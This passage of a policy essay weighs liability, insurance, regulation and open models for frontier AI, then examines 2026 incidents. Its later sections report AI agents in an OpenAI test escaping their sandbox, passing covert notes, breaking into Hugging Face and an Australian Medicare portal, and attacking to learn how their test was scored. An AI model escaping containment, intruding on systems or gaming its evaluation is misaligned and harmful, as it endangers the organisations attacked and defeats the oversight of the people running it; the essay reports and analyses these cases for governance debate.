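Under a rule of permission, a firm learns about harm to its customers because they complain or go elsewhere, but people who live next to its factory can't do either. Thierer relies mainly on the courts to deal with harm to these neighbours. If a firm has to pay for the injuries it causes, it has a reason to look for them and prevent them. If the payment equals the harm, the firm will treat a stranger's loss as its own without an official telling it what to do, roughly as a higher price for tin leads firms to use less of it.

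The economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is likely to succeed in a 1984 article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety". He compared making firms pay for harm with making them follow safety rules set in advance, and found that the choice depends on four factors.

- Knowledge: who knows more about the risk, the firm or the regulator?
- Ability to pay: could the firm pay for all the harm it might do?
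- The chance of a lawsuit: would anybody actually sue?
- Administrative cost: which system is cheaper to run?

Knowledge usually favours liability, for much the same reason Hayek gave. A firm generally knows its own machines and what it would cost to make them safer. Shavell makes an exception for risks that take special research or expertise to understand, because a regulator may be better placed to pay for that work. Administrative cost also tends to favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors also visit firms that would never have had one. The other two considerations favour regulation.

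Suppose a chemical warehouse has a 5 per cent chance each year of a fire that would do £20 million of damage to its neighbours. Sprinklers costing £300,000 a year would reduce the chance to 2 per cent. Average damage would fall from £1 million a year to £400,000, so the sprinklers are worth twice what they cost. A company with £50 million would install them, because it would have to pay for all the damage.

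A company with only £5 million can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The sprinklers would cut its average payment from £250,000 to £100,000. It would spend £300,000 to save £150,000, so it leaves the sprinklers out. Any company with less than £10 million would do the same. Raising the damages wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay even the original sum.

A rich company may also leave the sprinklers out if its neighbours are unlikely to sue successfully. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that they would trace the damage to the company and win, the sprinklers save it £240,000 on average, which is still less than they cost. In principle a court could make up for this by multiplying the damages by two and a half, but it would have to know that the chance was 40 per cent, and the company would have to be able to pay £50 million.

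Shavell listed several reasons why injured people don't sue. The harm may be spread thinly across many people, it may take years to appear, or nobody may be able to show which firm caused it, and all three were true of leaded petrol.

Asbestos shows what happens when claims arrive late. Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, went into bankruptcy in 1982 with thousands of lawsuits against it, many from workers who had breathed the dust decades earlier. The fund that took over the claims soon ran short of money, and most victims received a small part of what a court might have awarded. The lawsuits did uncover valuable information, but it was more than 40 years old by then. It included letters from 1935 in which asbestos executives agreed that the less publicity the disease received, the better.

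Safety rules also have weaknesses. An official who requires sprinklers in every chemical warehouse will require them even in one that stands alone in a field, where a fire would hurt nobody. Hayek would have expected this mistake, and liability avoids it. Shavell concluded that the best policy will often combine rules and liability, in a balance that depends on the four considerations. He also thought that a firm that obeys a safety rule should usually remain liable, because otherwise it would have no reason to do more than the rule requires.

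His conditions partly get round the symmetry objection. An official who can't predict what a new product will do may still be able to find out whether its maker has £5 million or £5 billion, and whether injured people could trace their injuries to the product. The official still needs a rough idea of how much damage is possible, but that takes less knowledge than a forecast. There is a good case for permission where a maker knows more than the regulator, could pay for the damage and would face a lawsuit. If the maker couldn't pay or nobody would sue, the threat of a lawsuit won't give it enough reason to take care.

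### What insurers can price

Insurance can sometimes solve the problem of the poor company. Suppose the law required the owner of the £5 million warehouse to insure against the full £20 million. An insurer whose premiums just covered its average payouts would charge £1 million a year without sprinklers and £400,000 with them. The owner would install the sprinklers, spending £300,000 to save £600,000 in premiums.

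The insurer has to check that the sprinklers are there, so its inspector does much the same job as a safety official. But the insurer competes for business, loses money if it misjudges the risk, and pools claims from many firms, all of which should appeal to someone who accepts Hayek's argument. If the insurer can't observe what its customers do, however, it has to charge them all the same premium, and they then have less reason to take care than they had without insurance.

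Insurers set prices mostly from records of past losses, which are plentiful for warehouse fires. A new kind of product has no such records, so insurers must guess, charge extra for their uncertainty, or refuse to cover it.

They also need the losses to be independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of causing £10 million of damage this year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never see more than 20, so £200 million is nearly always enough. But if all 1,000 firms use the same component, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing in all of them at once, there will be either no claims or £10 billion of them. The average payout is £100,000 a firm in both cases, but in the second the insurer would need £10 billion available to pay the claims if the component failed.

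American nuclear power raised this problem in the 1950s. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident might do $7 billion in property damage, and private insurers would cover only $60 million for each plant. Congress added $500 million of public cover and limited the industry's total liability to the combined $560 million. If it had required full insurance, probably nobody would have built a plant, so the requirement would have worked as a ban. Instead, the public bore most of the risk of a very large accident, and the plants' owners had less reason to worry about one. Even with insurance, lawmakers still have to choose whether to permit or prohibit a danger of that size.

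### Old law for new technology

The law professor Gregory Dickinson thinks general laws against fraud and injury, many of them centuries old, can deal with almost any technology. In *Law Proofing the Future* he opposes statutes aimed at particular inventions, partly because of the knowledge problem. To write the best possible rules for self-driving cars, he argues, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, how people drive in each town, how bad the roads and weather are, and how much risk each person will accept for convenience.

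Dickinson adds that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until someone has to choose. He didn't know how much fire insurance he wanted until he bought a house, so no computer could have collected that preference beforehand.

His other illustration is alcohol. After at least a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. He asks how legislators could then write wise laws about a technology that is only a few years old. When they try, he says, they turn temporary guesses into binding rules and "error becomes law". Yet many governments limit how much alcohol drivers may have in their blood without knowing whether wine is good for the heart or how much risk each driver would accept. They need to know only that drinking makes crashes more likely. Shavell's conditions also explain why people don't leave the matter to lawsuits, since a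 drunk driver who kills a family can rarely pay the damages.

The knowledge problem is a fair objection to any law meant to strike the best balance between all of a technology's costs and benefits. Dickinson holds legislators to that standard, but courts can't meet it either. In most injury cases, an American court has to decide whether the defendant was careless by judging whether some further precaution would have been worth its cost, which also takes local knowledge. A court has the advantage of studying one accident that has already happened, with lawyers on both sides who want to find the facts. But its judgment comes too late to prevent that injury, and it may be a poor guide for the next firm.

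Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. The firm uses its own knowledge to decide which precautions are worthwhile. This form of liability probably suits Hayek's argument best, but it is awkward for Wildavsky's followers, because he blamed it for driving useful products off the market. Dickinson says strict liability may be desirable for some new technologies, but points out that American law has mostly taken the opposite approach.

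Dickinson is most persuasive on how courts cope with machines that nobody fully understands. After some Toyota cars seemed to accelerate by themselves, a federal judge in 2013 let a claim proceed even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the exact software fault. Dickinson connects the case with an old doctrine that presumes carelessness in accidents that normally happen only through carelessness. California's highest court took a similar approach in 1980 to DES, a pregnancy drug that caused cancer in some users' daughters. The daughters couldn't tell which of many companies had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them claim from the main manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

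In both cases, judges made lawsuits possible where Shavell would have expected none. But the DES ruling came decades after the women had taken the drug, and a new rule of proof doesn't help if the company has no money or nobody has noticed the harm.

Where nobody can show that a firm was at fault, Dickinson would prefer people to insure themselves, as they already do for medical bills. This compensates the victim and may well be cheaper than a lawsuit. But unless the victim's insurer can recover its payout from the firm, the firm loses nothing and has no reason to change the product. This is a serious gap in the argument from knowledge, because innovators were supposed to learn about the harm they do to others from remedies after the event.

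Thierer's own position creates a similar gap. He strongly defends Section 230, a 1996 law that protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He says that many popular sites might not have survived without it, and that injured people should pursue the users responsible. Dickinson criticises the law for favouring one technology, since offline businesses get no such protection. Thierer may be right that lawsuits would have shut down useful services, but he objects to official approval for the same reason. A website that doesn't need approval or have to pay damages has little financial reason to find out whom it is hurting.

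## The case for dispersed oversight of frontier AI

People who apply Hayek and Wildavsky to frontier AI agree that no single authority should decide which models the public may use, but they disagree about what governments should do instead. Some would leave the decision to the market, and some want developers to publish their models. Others want public spending on defences against misuse, which probably requires a more capable government than licensing does.

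### Can governments regulate AI at all?

In his essay for the International Center for Law & Economics, Jeffrey Depp complains that politicians argue over whether Congress, federal agencies or the states should regulate AI. He thinks they should first ask whether any government can do it effectively. He believes none can, because governments lack the knowledge, incentives and institutional capacity to regulate something that changes so quickly.

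Depp argues in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* for relying on competition, because a developer whose model is unreliable or unsafe loses customers to a rival that fixes the problem. He expects this pressure to work much faster than regulation. He adds that a fixed rule may prevent the use that would have revealed a danger.

Customers can punish some faults. A law firm whose chatbot invents court cases, for example, will soon look for another chatbot. But customers have little reason to punish a developer for harm that falls only on strangers.

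Other writers make much the same argument from Hayek's account of prices. Econlib's *Is AI Dumber Than a Cat?* cites his 1945 essay to argue that the state should leave AI alone, because prices contain more information than politics does. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), a reply to Acemoglu, argues that the worldwide production chain behind AI has too many interdependent parts for anyone to direct. Both are probably right about production, but their arguments don't help with harm that has no price.

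Depp's position may be milder than his flat "no" suggests. According to the Committee for Justice, where he works, he doesn't want a "regulatory vacuum" and asks policymakers for humility about what they can know in advance. But if he accepts some rules, somebody must know enough to write them, and the dispute is then about which rules to adopt.

How much regulators know also depends partly on the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a duty to report incidents lets regulators learn of dangers they would otherwise never hear about. The paper adds that the act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which the act distinguishes from general-purpose models. Depp could call this a small knowledge problem, since legislators had to know roughly what an incident would look like before they could require reports, though they can amend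 the definition. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that AI might help regulators predict whether a rule will work.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, also opposes licensing but doesn't go as far as Depp. On 12 June 2026 the American government used its export-control powers to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers because it saw no other way to comply. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) objected that a few officials had taken away a product used by millions without publishing their reasons. They asked Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilians in charge.

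Two well-known opponents of licensing accept that legislators can know enough to set standards for frontier models. They object mainly to arbitrary power, but the secrecy is also a problem because, if officials don't give their reasons, nobody who knows the product can point out a mistake and nobody outside the government can check later whether the fear was justified. One reader of the article replied that a statute would still leave open who writes the standard and who certifies that a model meets it.

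### Open models as a safety measure

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticises the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safety measures. This criticism is a little unfair, because the bill mostly left developers to write their own safety plans.

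AEI bases its alternative on Wildavsky's work, including his rule that a system can't adapt to new dangers if its parts never face risk. It concludes that open-source AI is a "cornerstone of any AI safety strategy".

Wildavsky's ideas don't establish that conclusion on their own, since they would apply equally to closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The argument presumably also assumes that thousands of people can run, test and alter a published model, so they conduct many more trials than its developer could. The history of software gives this some support. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, says that in the 1980s most people expected software to advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Code that anybody may read and improve now runs most of the internet.

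The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer can read source code and spot a faulty line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers and nobody can yet tell what most of them do. Outsiders with a copy of the weights can still run experiments that a closed service wouldn't allow, such as changing some of the numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that open models may help researchers study the risks, while closed ones may make it easier to monitor how people use them. The developer of a closed model can see a thousand customers trying the same fraud, but if each of them runs an open model on their own computer, nobody sees the pattern. Publishing a model therefore lets more people examine it but makes it harder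 to pool reports of its use, and pooling matters most for the rarest harms.

The Recovery premise is a bigger problem. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because it ran them on computers it controlled. A developer that has published a model's weights can't get the copies back. Wildavsky's rule about letting the parts face risks makes sense when a warehouse tries an open model, loses some parcels and warns other warehouses. It makes much less sense when somebody uses an open model to help make a virus, because the risk spreads beyond the part that took it.

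### Defences in many places

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on a comparison with electricity rather than on a general distrust of regulators. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to adapt.

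One of their examples is a program that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" what doctors already knew. This is good evidence that testing by the developer isn't enough, but weaker evidence for leaving each hospital to discover such failures on its own, because researchers measured the failure by comparing the warnings with thousands of patients' records.

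Their argument about misuse is close to Hayek's, with the developer as the central authority. A fraudster trying to trick a company's employee might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a friendly email. Each request is innocent in itself. The model has no information to distinguish a sales campaign from a theft, because only the sender knows how he will use the email. A developer that tried to stop every such use would also have to refuse many honest customers.

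They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block fake websites, and employers can train their staff. These defences already exist to stop human fraudsters, and they work whichever model wrote the email.

Most of their other proposals, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government, would be useful however AI develops. They treat open models, competition between developers and having several regulators separately. These measures, they say, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They therefore recommend these measures "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course. This is a significant concession, because governments can't recall a published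 model, although they can appoint a new regulator.

### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change employment slowly but doubts that its dangers will be slow too. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because new abilities emerge that even its developers didn't know about. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous, but he doesn't describe the rules in detail.

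Depp and Thompson start from almost the same fact, that nobody knows what a new model will do. Depp concludes that governments should hold back, while Thompson concludes that companies should. As in the dispute over the precautionary principle, this ignorance alone isn't enough to show which of them is right.

Thompson has a strong point about speed. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise, so their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse. It may not cover accidents either. They argued in a 2025 essay that AI's risks arise mainly from putting it to use, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an unreleased model. They also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. That is sensible, but it assumes that a system that behaves well in small tests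 will behave well later. They may be right that deception by a model is an engineering problem, but that wouldn't make it easy to solve.

On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the balance between attackers and defenders. For years, programs called fuzzers have found software flaws faster than people can, by feeding random input into a program until it breaks. Anyone can download fuzzers, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that things went less smoothly in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

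They point out that making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and tacit know-how as well as instructions, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Terrorists, like Hayek's central planner, have trouble acquiring tacit knowledge. This obstacle would shrink if AI became good at turning laboratory skill into written instructions, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to do with other kinds of skill.

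They object to restricting access mainly because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the methods are widely known and other countries can catch up within months. Governments would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions might fail all at once.

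A simple calculation shows the strength and limits of this argument. Suppose 100 criminals want to use AI to attack hospitals, and a restriction on access stops 90 of them. If the hospitals instead had five separate defences, each stopping half of the attackers who reached it, about three would succeed. That is fewer than the ten who get past the restriction, and the defences would still work if the restriction failed. But if governments and hospitals have built only two of the five defences, 25 attackers get through. Adding the restriction is then well worth it, since it cuts that number to two or three.

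Kapoor and Narayanan would probably accept much of this. They say that restricting access may help in the short run, and they don't strongly object to pre-release evaluations if these give defenders time to prepare. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies still have weak defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI companies' schemes to help defenders are not enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan are frank about why governments haven't done more. Legislators would have to vote the money, agencies would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to pass warnings quickly to thousands of organisations. The American federal government isn't known for doing such things well, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather improve ordinary government than rely on such orders. This conflicts with Depp's version of the argument, which holds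 that government lacks the capacity to deal with AI. If Depp is right, much of the money for resilience will be wasted. But if government can learn to do this work, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, it could probably learn to do some regulation too.

### A few developers, many users

Millions of people use AI, but only a handful of companies can build the most capable models. Hayek's objection to central planning therefore applies much better to AI's users than to its developers. A market with a few suppliers is closer to monopoly, which he called a halfway house between central planning and competition, than to the competitive tin market he used as an example. When a developer decides which requests its model will refuse, it sets one rule for everybody, and it knows as little about most of the people affected as a government official would.

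Narayanan and Kapoor rank those who could control an AI system from the most central to the least: governments, model developers, the firms that build applications, the organisations that use them, and individual users. They usually want control to be as far down this list as possible, but deregulation may move it only from governments to model developers.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has made a related argument that widely available AI is a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But if most people got that AI from Meta, they would still be largely dependent on one company despite their wide access.

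Defenders of the market deny that it is so concentrated. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that AI showed "vibrant innovation and competition". Rivalry between even a few developers is useful because a security researcher who can't get what she needs from one company can try another, which she couldn't do with a single national agency. Wildavsky might still have worried, since he wanted a variety of technologies as well as owners.

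Competition can also make companies careless. Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to cut corners on safety have been extremely common, for instance among steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers. These firms could leave workers or customers to bear the cost, and the races ended when regulation made the firms bear it. In self-driving cars, by contrast, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed. But Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence, so the case supports combining markets with regulation and gives little support to Depp's claim that only markets can do the job.

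Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the man on the spot, but some of the people in that position in AI are asking for a central way to slow development. Axios reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. The signatories may not be typical of their colleagues, and they know far more about building models than about the hospitals that use them. But they hold much of the dispersed knowledge about what the next model might be able to do, and the argument for dispersed oversight implies that governments should respect such knowledge.

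### One model under many products

A thousand firms may sell different AI products that all run on the same model. These products share the model's faults, so they are less independent as experiments than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when malicious programs called worms spread from computer to computer because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Suppose 600 of the thousand products use the most popular model, and somebody discovers a phrase that makes that model reveal customers' data. The same phrase then works against 600 firms. If the products were spread evenly over ten models with different weaknesses, it would work against 100.

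Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting access to models because licences and bans would leave fewer of them on the market. They are probably right about that effect, but customers can also narrow the market by all choosing the best model. Publishing models doesn't guarantee variety either. A witness at a House hearing, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, warned that Chinese models could become the default foundation of the world's digital economy, bringing built-in censorship and uncertain security. The witness wanted capable American open-weight models as an alternative.

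Even separate developers may produce similar models. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. Ten companies that train transformers on much the same text are unlikely to be running ten independent trials.

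A shared fault may at least be easier to repair. The developer of a closed model can fix the fault once for all 600 products, but if the 600 firms run their own copies of an open model, each has to install the repair, and some never will. A regulator who wants both the variety that limits how far a fault spreads and the central control that speeds up repairs may have to ask for several closed suppliers, or for open models whose users can at least receive warnings.

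### How far behind are open models?

The lag is the time between a closed model's gaining some ability and an open-weight model's matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimated it at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier abilities and those available to the public at a few months at most. (They were also counting paid access to closed models.)

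A shorter estimate comes from the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, which says that cheap Chinese models "may nearly match" Fable's hacking abilities a month after the White House blocked it. Heritage is arguing against heavier regulation, and "may nearly" is vague. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026), Chilson said on 30 June that Chinese companies had turned to open models partly because they couldn't keep up with America's closed ones. That gives a different impression, but both could be right, since Chinese companies could be close behind American ones and still be unable to overtake them.

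These figures may understate the lag that matters, because researchers usually estimate the lag from standard tests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that such tests are weak evidence of how useful a model is in real work. An open model might match a closed one on a test and still be much less useful to a criminal.

Opponents of restriction argue that if a dangerous ability will be freely available in three months, a government that blocks a closed model causes a lot of trouble for a short delay, and should spend the time and money on defences instead. The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can repair their systems. Suppose hospitals repair a tenth of their remaining weak computers each month. They would repair 27 per cent in three months and 72 per cent in a year. A large software company might repair everything in three weeks, so a three-month delay would be plenty for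 it, but most hospitals would still be exposed when the delay ended.

Supporters of restriction can reply that the lag isn't fixed. Some open-weight developers are thought to rely on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If followers learn partly by copying, they would take longer to match a model that its developer kept private, so the speed at which they match released models can't show how quickly they would match a private one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, and tighter controls on chips, according to Axios. He also says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

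In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, officials and legislators in Washington were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. Congress is also considering a bill to promote them, which passed its subcommittee on 1 September. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans' office, says the bill would have the Department of Commerce support the use of American open models, partly by identifying barriers to it. An American ban wouldn't remove the Chinese models from the internet, and it would leave American defenders with fewer tools. Promoting open models also carries a risk, because the government can't recall a model that it has helped to spread.

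The lag also gives regulators some warning, a benefit that neither side emphasises. While closed models stay ahead, testing them shows roughly what anyone will be able to do with an open model a few months later. If a regulator finds that a closed model can break into a common type of hospital computer, it knows that hospitals should replace that computer soon, without having to forecast the future of AI. This foresight is limited to dangers that someone thinks to test for, and a lag of three months leaves little time to act on it. It would disappear if an open model took the lead, because the public would get the new ability at the same time as the testers.

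## Who has found the risks of frontier AI

Until 2026, people arguing about frontier AI had to rely on evidence from other technologies: drugs, petrol and encryption. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out a task by taking many steps on a computer, had broken into other organisations' systems. For two of these break-ins, technical reports and government emails show in some detail who noticed, how long it took and whom they told.

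### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for anyone who wants to share them. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder got into part of its systems. The company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts, caught the intrusion within days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack, but the company didn't know which model it used. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

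The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment, but they got onto the internet and then into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August explains how the company discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off about strange activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI learned from this reply that its agents were the attackers.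 Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out the reply as his favourite detail.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report supports this only in part, because OpenAI's alarm came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and at first seemed unrelated to it. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving, but they had to compare credentials to discover that they were investigating the same incident.

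Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded actions to go through. They first gave the logs to frontier models through the developers' own services, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a developer can't tell from a request what the sender wants it for. Hugging Face adds that it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. (The company also has a commercial interest in open ones.)

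### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble almost two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run got a task it couldn't complete without files from the internet, and tried to break out to fetch them. Other agents began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

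On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought down the shared service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

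Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. This could reflect a lack of knowledge, if staff missed a sign, or poor motives or judgement, if they understood it and carried on. OpenAI's own report mostly suggests a lack of knowledge. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the notes in early July, or how much the agents' communication mattered.

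If that is right, the Dispersion premise can be true inside a single company. One team had seen the notes in May and the staff on call had seen them in June, but the people in charge of the response in July still didn't know about them. A regulator might have done no better, since an inspector who questioned those leaders on 6 July would have heard about a compromised software service but probably nothing about agents working together. However, the account is OpenAI's own, and a company in its position has good reason to prefer looking uninformed to looking careless. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

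The repair of 5 July is a problem for the Recovery premise. Staff noticed an error and corrected it within a day or two, as the premise requires, but the correction lasted only about a day. They had closed particular gaps, but OpenAI was still giving very persistent agents tasks that some of the agents could not complete.

### A review on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

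The reviewers also revised OpenAI's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. In July OpenAI had said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. According to the reviewers, the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked, because they expected a check on how they had obtained those answers. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Three outsiders improved on the company's first explanation after spending six days there, which is a reason to let more people investigate.

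OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could cover, excluded its own response from the review, and could remove anything that wasn't already public. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The remaining records were so extensive that the reviewers had AI agents read much of them, although they describe these agents as often unreliable. The reviewers took no payment for the review, but METR depends on good relations with developers. In a footnote, they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. Other reviewers who depend on a developer's invitation will have the same worry, and most may not mention it.

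### An email to Services Australia

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice its intruder. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

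As far as those documents show, nobody knew about the break-in for up to 54 days. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had found it while looking back through billions of agent runs. The company then took 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public announcement on 24 September.

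OpenAI could easily have mentioned the break-in sooner, at a meeting on 1 September between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Australia's deputy prime minister. Critics complained that it hadn't, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. Jason Kwon, the company's head of strategy, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, citing the BBC, reports his explanation that staff had treated the break-in as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. The people who understood the break-in evidently didn't realise how much it would matter to a government.

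The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Outsiders can't easily check this. The government published only the recommendations from its own review, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes. OpenAI disclosed a later intrusion in New South Wales more quickly, and Kwon told the committee that the company had informed the state government within 48 hours.

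### Anthropic and the British testers

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach dated from April. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, later told the Australian committee that after the attack on Hugging Face the company had searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government sites. TVN24 quotes him as saying that it found none. One company's accident had led a rival to check its own records, as defenders of decentralisation would expect. Anthropic could do this because Hugging Face and OpenAI had published what happened.

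The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a report in August on 122 test runs. In that episode, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code. Hayek would have liked this example, since the maintainer knew the project and had the power to refuse. But it also shows how much can depend on one person's attention, and many projects have nobody who reads every contribution carefully.

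OpenAI searched billions of runs before it found the Medicare break-in. A tester who can choose the conditions, as in a drug trial, may need far fewer runs. That weakens the claim in the Discovery premise that finding hidden dangers takes many independent users.

### Who knew what

| Knowledge | Who had it | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were getting out of the test environment | Some OpenAI staff, from about 26 May | OpenAI's incident leaders and the agents' possible targets |
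| Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face and its customers |
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | Nobody until 20 July | Both companies |
| An agent had entered the Medicare portal | Nobody for up to 54 days, then only OpenAI for 29 | Services Australia |
| Models could sustain long cyberattacks | Developers and the UK institute, before the July disclosure | Anyone with weak defences |

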